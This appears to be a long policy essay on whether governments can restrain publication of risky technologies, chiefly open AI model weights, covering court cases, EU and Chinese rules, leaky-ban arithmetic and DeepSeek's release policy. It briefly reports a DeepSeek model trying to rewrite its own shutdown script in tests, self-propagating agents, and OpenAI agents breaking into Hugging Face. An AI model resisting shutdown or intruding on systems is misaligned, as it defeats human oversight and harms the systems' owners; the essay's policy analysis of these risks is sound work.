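The closest precedent for restraining the publication of a file concerns 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. Defense Distributed complied, but others had already put copies on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

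In 2015 the group sued, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it post these and other gun files while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one.

The majority compared the harms of a mistaken ruling in either direction, without deciding whether the files were speech or whether the restriction was constitutional. If the judges wrongly kept the restriction, Defense Distributed would lose its rights until the end of the case. If they wrongly lifted it, the newly posted files "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign websites. The majority thought a temporary harm to speech weighed less than a permanent harm to national security.

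The court's reasoning here is the argument from option value, and it has two weaknesses. The judges inferred that the harm would be permanent because the files would be, without asking how likely the new files were to cause any harm. They also treated the loss of free speech as reversible, although American courts have regarded even a brief loss of it as an irreparable injury since a 1976 Supreme Court case. Judge Edith Jones objected in dissent that the majority had allowed the government to restrain publication without examining whether it had the power to do so.

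The temporary restraint lasted more than five years. In the summer of 2018 the State Department settled the case, agreed to let the group publish the files and paid almost $40,000 towards its legal costs. Defense Distributed began posting on 27 July. Four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson then began selling the files to American customers, reasoning that the order covered only free posting online. The Commerce Department later took over responsibility for most such files. It normally exempts published material from its rules, but it now requires a licence to post certain gun files that are ready for a printer or milling machine.

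The Liberator files spread anyway and remained available, and other people published better designs. In 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon made without regulated gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since used it. The restraint may have delayed Defense Distributed's newer files, but it did not stop printable guns from improving. The Liberator is a poor weapon, so the permanence of its files has mattered much less than a reader of the 2016 judgment might expect.

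A skilled hobbyist can design a gun at home, which is why restraining one group achieved so little, but only a small number of companies can train a leading AI model. If a government stopped those companies from publishing, no hobbyist could fill the gap. After publication this difference mostly disappears, because people can download the weights instead of training a model. Downloading a 500-gigabyte model at 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours, which is slow but practical.

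### Whether weights are speech

The Fifth Circuit avoided the free-speech question, but requiring a licence to publish weights would raise it again. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

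An essay in Lawfare argues, to the contrary, that language models themselves have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The least-restrictive-means requirement resembles the criterion that no lesser measure would do. Rozenshtein's distinction is more convincing for most users, who never look at a model's weights, than for interpretability researchers, who do.

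Protected speech can still be regulated. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech but found that the order targeted what the program did. The magazine had argued that an order was useless because the program was already all over the internet. The trial judge had replied that accepting this argument would encourage people to spread a forbidden file as widely as possible before a court could act. That is a good reason not to let a leak excuse the person who caused it, but DeCSS continued to circulate.

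Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it.

Vagle's advice is prudent because a mistake could be permanent. If Congress passed a licensing law without these protections and a court suspended it, a developer could publish its weights the next day, and no later amendment or appeal would bring them back. But the protections have a drawback for supporters of strict precaution, because they put the burden of proof on the government. An American licensing law therefore could not safely keep weights private until the developer has proved that the risks are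 under control, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes.

### While copies circulate

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

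The provider of a closed model can fully comply by turning off its servers. Once weights have been downloaded, a recall may mean little, because the Act defines these measures by their aim. Withdrawal is a measure "aiming to" keep an AI system from being supplied, and recall is one aiming to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions cover AI systems rather than models, so lawyers would have to adapt them. A provider could delete its official copy, warn users and ask them to stop. If it released the weights under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, it might not even be able to withdraw its permission, because that licence grants irrevocable rights.

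Governments can also apply a ban to companies that distribute or use the model. A hosting site can compare every upload with a digital fingerprint of the banned file. This finds exact copies, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. To find altered copies, a site would need to compare the weights themselves. That takes more work, especially on a site as large as Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and it could still miss heavily altered versions. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips but usually not what they run, and inspecting every customer's data would destroy much of the confidentiality that customers pay for.

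A ban on deploying self-propagating agents is easier to enforce at this point than a ban on publishing weights, because a running agent is easier to notice than an idle file. Cloud providers could check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power. AI models struggled to pass such checks in the British AI Security Institute's tests. Providers could also cut off machines that were sending copies of an agent elsewhere.

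A ban is easiest to enforce against ordinary businesses. A bank or hospital has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and it gains little from breaking the law when a legal model is almost as good. In a similar ban in 2024, the United States prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans or updating existing copies. Kaspersky closed its American business within weeks, although customers could lawfully keep using the software they had. However, a language model does not soon become useless without updates, as antivirus software does.

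A large share of open-model use passes through companies that a government could order to stop serving the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled roughly 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models without the users downloading the weights.

Gomes argues that if a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, such users will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and private copies, where officials see less. His evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom had evidence or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people break workplace rules about AI but doesn't measure how many obey them, and an employer's policy deters less than a statute. His evidence of smuggling concerns chips, not models.

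The two views are compatible. Suppose 900 companies use a model through cloud services that officials can audit, and 100 run it privately. After a ban, 850 of the 900 switch to a legal model and 50 keep using the banned one in secret. Total use falls by 85%, while hidden use rises by half. The ban succeeds if the model's danger comes from careless use by businesses. If the danger comes mainly from people who want to hide, the ban has removed the wrong users and may have left officials with less information.

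Gomes accepts that more people could be monitored if they used supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access through cloud services. He prefers to leave the weights open and build controls into the chips, which could verify what they were running and limit unapproved work. Such chips might detect misuse that no publication ban could prevent. But Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would remain in use for years, and that chips that report on their owners raise privacy concerns.

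### Punishing misuse

Criminal law applies wherever the weights came from. Unauthorised hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, and a prosecutor does not have to find every copy of a model to convict someone who used one to commit a crime. Opponents of precaution generally prefer this approach, which punishes misuse and does not affect lawful users.

Enforcement depends on catching people. When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, no provider has records that investigators can demand. Police have to trace the attacker from the damage, and the attacker may be abroad. Punishment also deters a fraudster, who wants to enjoy the money, far better than someone willing to die in an attack.

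The larger problem is that prosecution comes after the harm. China imprisoned He Jiankui only after the edited children had been born. His conviction could still discourage other scientists, who would each need a clinic, patients and colleagues to repeat the experiment. Punishing a developer for publishing model weights might also discourage others, but it would not remove the copies already made, which people can run and share without the developer's help.

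### What a leaky ban achieves

Partial enforcement is weakest when one leak is enough. Suppose that any one of k people would use a model to cause a catastrophe if they obtained it, and that each has a probability r of getting it despite the ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| People who would misuse it | Each has a 10% chance of getting it | Each has a 50% chance of getting it |
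|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A leaky ban therefore helps if very few people are both able and willing to cause the harm, but does almost nothing if hundreds are. The formula also assumes that each person searches separately, but once somebody posts a working link, everyone can find it, and r rises for all of them together. The ban then helps mostly by preventing the first leak, or by delaying it long enough for defenders to prepare.

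Partial enforcement can be enough to end an outbreak of self-propagating agents. If each copy leaves 1.5 successors on average, a single agent has about 58 descendants in the tenth generation. If faster detection reduces the average to 0.9, the line dies out after about ten copies in total. Defenders could therefore end the outbreak by preventing 40% of the replication, as long as the agent did not learn to avoid them and nobody restarted it.

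When harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud or abusive images, a ban can help even if some people evade it. If it stops 80% of the people who would misuse a model and the rest do no more damage than before, it prevents 80% of the harm. But criminals are less likely to obey than everyone else. A ban that stopped 90% of lawful users and 30% of criminals would remove most of the model's benefits but prevent less than a third of the harm. That would be a bad trade-off for a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on, but a much better one for a tool with few lawful uses, such as an image generator altered to produce child abuse material.

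## What states outside a ban do to its value

States outside a ban undermine it more for some technologies than for others, though opponents of a national ban often call it pointless while any capable state stays out, because people can get the technology there. A non-signatory state (one not bound by the ban) could defeat a regional ban on gene drives with a single release, but it can do much less to undermine a ban on editing embryos.

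### When one defector is enough

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett 2007) sorts global problems by how countries' efforts combine. In what Barrett calls a weakest-link problem, such as smallpox eradication, one failure ruins the result for everybody. Until the last natural case of smallpox, in Somalia in 1977, no country was safe from a new outbreak. In other problems the harm adds up country by country. If a country that emits a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases stopped, global emissions would fall by roughly a tenth even if no other country acted.

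The objection has little force where harm adds up, because each country's ban prevents that country's share. It is much stronger for weakest-link problems, though Barrett is less pessimistic about these than one might expect. Governments are tempted to leave the effort to others when harm adds up, but in a weakest-link problem, a government that wants the result has good reason to do its part once the others have done theirs, since it would otherwise lose the whole benefit. Somalia, for example, wanted to be rid of smallpox, and other countries helped supply the money and staff it needed. The objection is harder to answer when a capable government doesn't want the ban to succeed.

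Harm from heritable genome editing mostly grows with the number of children edited, so even if a clinic abroad edits embryos, Britain's ban still protects the children whom British clinics would otherwise have edited. Some couples will travel abroad for editing, but the edited children are still few.

A gene drive released in one country can undermine bans everywhere else the species lives. Mali's refusal achieves little if Burkina Faso releases a drive in a mosquito that lives in both countries. An American refusal hardly matters for that mosquito, which does not live in the United States. Model weights have no such geographic limit, because a company anywhere can supply them to anyone with an internet connection and enough hardware.

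Self-propagating agents are an intermediate case. An agent released in one country could reach all the others, but each country that quickly removes copies lowers the average number of new copies that each copy produces, which also helps its neighbours.

| Technology | What one non-signatory state can do | What a ban elsewhere still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Treat couples who travel there | Protects children conceived at home |
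| Gene drive | Change a species across its range | Little within that range |
| Open-weight release | Supply almost everyone | A delay, until an equivalent model appears |
| Self-propagating agent | Start an outbreak that crosses borders | Fewer outbreaks |

### Who has stayed outside

Treaty membership is a poor guide to which states would defect. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in drafting the Oviedo Convention and may join it, but none has signed. Canada and Australia still punish heritable editing with prison. China, also outside the convention, made it a crime after He Jiankui's experiment.

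The more important gaps are countries with no clear rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American startup working on embryo editing, had considered countries that might allow it, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research had shown the method to be safe. Looking for a permissive country is much weaker evidence of defection than a birth in one, but it suggests that national bans push some of the work abroad.

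The United States is the most prominent country outside the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it may be the wrong one to worry about with gene drives. President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate never approved it, so the convention's decisions do not bind the United States, where much of the research takes place. However, anyone who wanted to use a drive against African malaria mosquitoes would have to release it in Africa, where the governments are parties to the convention. American absence would matter more for a drive in rats, which live almost everywhere, including the United States.

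### How the Montreal Protocol brought outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced the same objection. If only some countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, production could move to the rest. To prevent this, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members later agreed to stop buying from non-members refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

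Staying outside the Montreal Protocol meant losing suppliers and customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, after a 1990 amendment, a fund that paid their added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Favourable circumstances helped the treaty. It could take effect only once countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had joined, so the members' market was large from the start. A few chemical companies made most of the supply and were developing substitutes. American officials had estimated that even if no other country cut CFCs, doing so would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth more than a trillion dollars, mainly from fewer skin cancers.

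Ozone loss also depends on how much is emitted, so the treaty could survive some cheating. Scientists found in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the cheating slowed the ozone layer's recovery slightly. By contrast, a single illegal release of model weights could make the model permanently available to everyone.

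Trade limits would also be harder to use against a company that publishes weights. Non-signatory states wanted to buy CFCs from members and sell to customers in member states. A foreign company that publishes weights, by contrast, gives away something that people in member states want. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that governments cannot embargo weights as they embargo equipment, and notes that every restriction that Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing.

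Developers still need revenue and chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before offering its newest model, and Sharma reports that its income from hosted access has tripled since it published the weights. Countries with a ban could refuse to buy hosted services from any company that published a dangerous model. They could also offer advanced chips to governments that joined. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so withholding them would not be a new threat, but restoring access might attract China as the Montreal fund attracted poorer countries. It would also help Chinese companies train stronger models, which would be a serious drawback if the agreement later collapsed.

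### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), K3 ranked fourth on an index that combines many benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

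Before Moonshot released the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, accused it of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table". Despite this vague threat, Moonshot published the weights on the promised day. No law forbade the release, and the officials were complaining about theft rather than danger, so the episode is not evidence that a developer would defy a ban.

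Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones have fallen. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months. A July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, depending on the ability measured (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). The institute compared Chinese open models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, so its estimate leaves out K3, which Uren considers a significant advance. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels group CFG, cites an estimate of about three months on average from the research organisation Epoch AI.

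Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Epoch's estimate uses an index of general capability, and a model can nearly match the leaders overall while remaining much weaker at something dangerous. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that an American and British government analysis rated the offensive hacking abilities of top Chinese models as significantly behind. To estimate how much time a ban would gain, a government needs to know the lag for the particular danger it fears.

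A ban's value also depends on whom it would restrain. In July 2026 the strongest open model from a Western company was Inkling, by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and it trailed the Chinese open models. A ban on publishing Inkling would not have delayed access to models that capable, because anyone could already download a better one. An American ban would delay access by three to seven months only if a company such as OpenAI were about to publish its best model.

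### What a delay of three months is worth

Suppose a company wants to publish such a model, its government forbids it, and a foreign equivalent appears three months later. The ban has prevented three months of harm. How much that matters depends on how quickly defences improve.

As in the earlier example of staged access, suppose that defenders fix a constant share d of the remaining vulnerable computer systems each month, with or without the ban, and that each month's harm is proportional to the number still vulnerable. If the foreign model arrives after m months, the share of the model's total harm that the ban prevents is

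1 − (1 − d)^m

| Share of remaining systems fixed each month | 3-month delay | 7-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 72% |
| 2% | 6% | 13% | 22% |

If repairs are fast, a three-month delay prevents more than a quarter of the harm, because the first months would have been the worst. If repairs are slow, most of the harm still happens after the foreign model arrives. If nobody repairs anything, the delay postpones the harm by three months without reducing it.

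The faster rate may be realistic for some software. Uren describes programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI give security companies early access to their strongest models, and reports that the maintainers of the Linux operating system disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, probably found with AI. But after a flaw is disclosed, the owner of every affected machine still has to install the repair.

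Suppose instead that a published model creates a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe each month until a vaccine programme is ready in two years. Without a ban, the chance of catastrophe over the two years is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21.4%. A three-month delay reduces it to 19%. This reduction matters when many lives are at stake, but it is far smaller than supporters of a ban would hope for. A second or third ban would not add to it, because if foreign developers stay three months behind, each new generation of models becomes available three months late and the delays do not accumulate.

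The foreign model also reduces the ban's burden on users, because researchers and hospitals that cannot download the domestic model in March can download the foreign one in June. Opponents who say that foreign releases make a ban useless should therefore accept that these releases also make it less burdensome for most users. The domestic developer gets no such relief, because its customers may stay with the foreign supplier. Sharma thinks the greater danger is that whole countries will come to depend on Chinese models and on the chips, cloud services and training sold around them.

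Foreign models can also help defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A ban meant to allow time for repairs would hold up some of them if it delayed models like this one.

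Governments also have to use the time a ban gives them. CFG complains that Europe funds computing centres and model training but spends comparatively little on defences against models it does not control. A government that adopted a ban and spent nothing on defences would be at the bottom of the table, or below it.

The delay a ban achieves depends on the best developer outside it, not on how many states have joined. If the United States and China both restricted publication, that developer might be the French company Mistral, which CFG places 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. At the faster repair rate, a 12-month delay would prevent 72% of the harm, compared with 27% for a three-month delay. The gap might also widen, because developers learn from each other's published models. For example, Thinking Machines has disclosed using an earlier Kimi model to train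 Inkling. China's participation would therefore add more to a ban than the participation of dozens of countries with no leading developer.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, adopted a policy under which it might withhold some models, although the objection usually assumes that Chinese companies will publish whatever they can build. The 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest open models and with the leading systems overall, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

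| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same approval, and written evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

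ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's own servers does not cover publishing its weights. Before doing that, DeepSeek must also test the model without the filters that surround its hosted service. In tests by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

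These rules are close to permission in stages. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) adds that for L2 models the company must prefer safeguards that still work after release and must consider publishing in steps. It must also record how much a release adds to existing danger, both on its own and cumulatively, which addresses many small increases that each look acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead.

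But a model's tier depends partly on what competitors have already released. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model first, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. DeepSeek's caution thus depends partly on its rivals' caution, and one careless competitor could loosen the rules for everyone who uses a similar scheme. The red lines would be a firmer limit, but only models at L2 or above get the further analysis that compares them with those lines.

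DeepSeek also judges itself, through a committee of at least seven members drawn from its own management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts join only when needed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, considers it uncertain whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy also binds no other company. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published it, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared beside a report that Alibaba had released another open model. Alibaba did not need approval under DeepSeek's rules, though they would probably have allowed a model that small.

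### What Beijing has decided so far

The Chinese government could bind all of these companies, and it has considered doing so. In early summer 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the talks. The article also describes a May meeting where Chinese legal experts proposed their own tiers. Developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be either barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

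The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much less restrictive for open models. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They would prohibit exports of core technology for models trained on sensitive national data, and of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI. But the controls would not cover technology that had already become public through open-source release, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). A ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as they applied.

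The draft therefore has a gap similar to the one in American export rules, which exempt published files. An automatic licence gives officials a record of the release but no chance to stop it. The prohibited items are a partial exception, since presumably no licence is available for them. If officials decided that a model's weights amounted to prohibited malware technology, the draft could block their publication.

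The ministry's stated reasons include preventing a loss of control over technologies and their improper proliferation, which are also reasons for a precautionary ban. But its catalogue also serves to protect China's technological lead. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them, and the October draft adds solar manufacturing alongside AI. A government that restricts exports to protect a lead may relax the restrictions when giving the technology away becomes more profitable.

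The Chinese government currently sees considerable benefit in openness. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, and within days Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed since late 2025, promised to publish one. An industry ministry official announced that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The figure counts downloads, not users, but officials plainly regard it as an achievement. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies have warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad.

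Webster argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development and security. In the same speech Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese law commits the state to development and security equally. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 but did not, so Webster infers that officials found the risk acceptable. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on China might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. Uren goes further and expects the period of frequent, highly capable open releases to end, but the October draft fits Webster's reading better.

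### What would settle the question

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The two countries could use the dialogue to negotiate a shared rule, such as a ban on publishing any model that fails an agreed test with its safeguards removed. DeepSeek already promises to run such tests on its own models, and Amodei has said that testing must be global to be effective.

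The first real evidence would come when a model failed. If Moonshot, Alibaba and their American competitors all kept failed models private, the objection would be much weaker until developers in other countries caught up. If one of them, or a company in a third country, published a frontier model despite the rule, opponents would be right that the ban had only delayed publication, and the release date would show by how long.

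Restraint is harder to observe than defection. A company may keep a model closed because it expects to earn more that way, as Alibaba may have done before July. To tell whether a company did so to comply or for business reasons, each government would need to see the other side's test results, including those for unreleased models.
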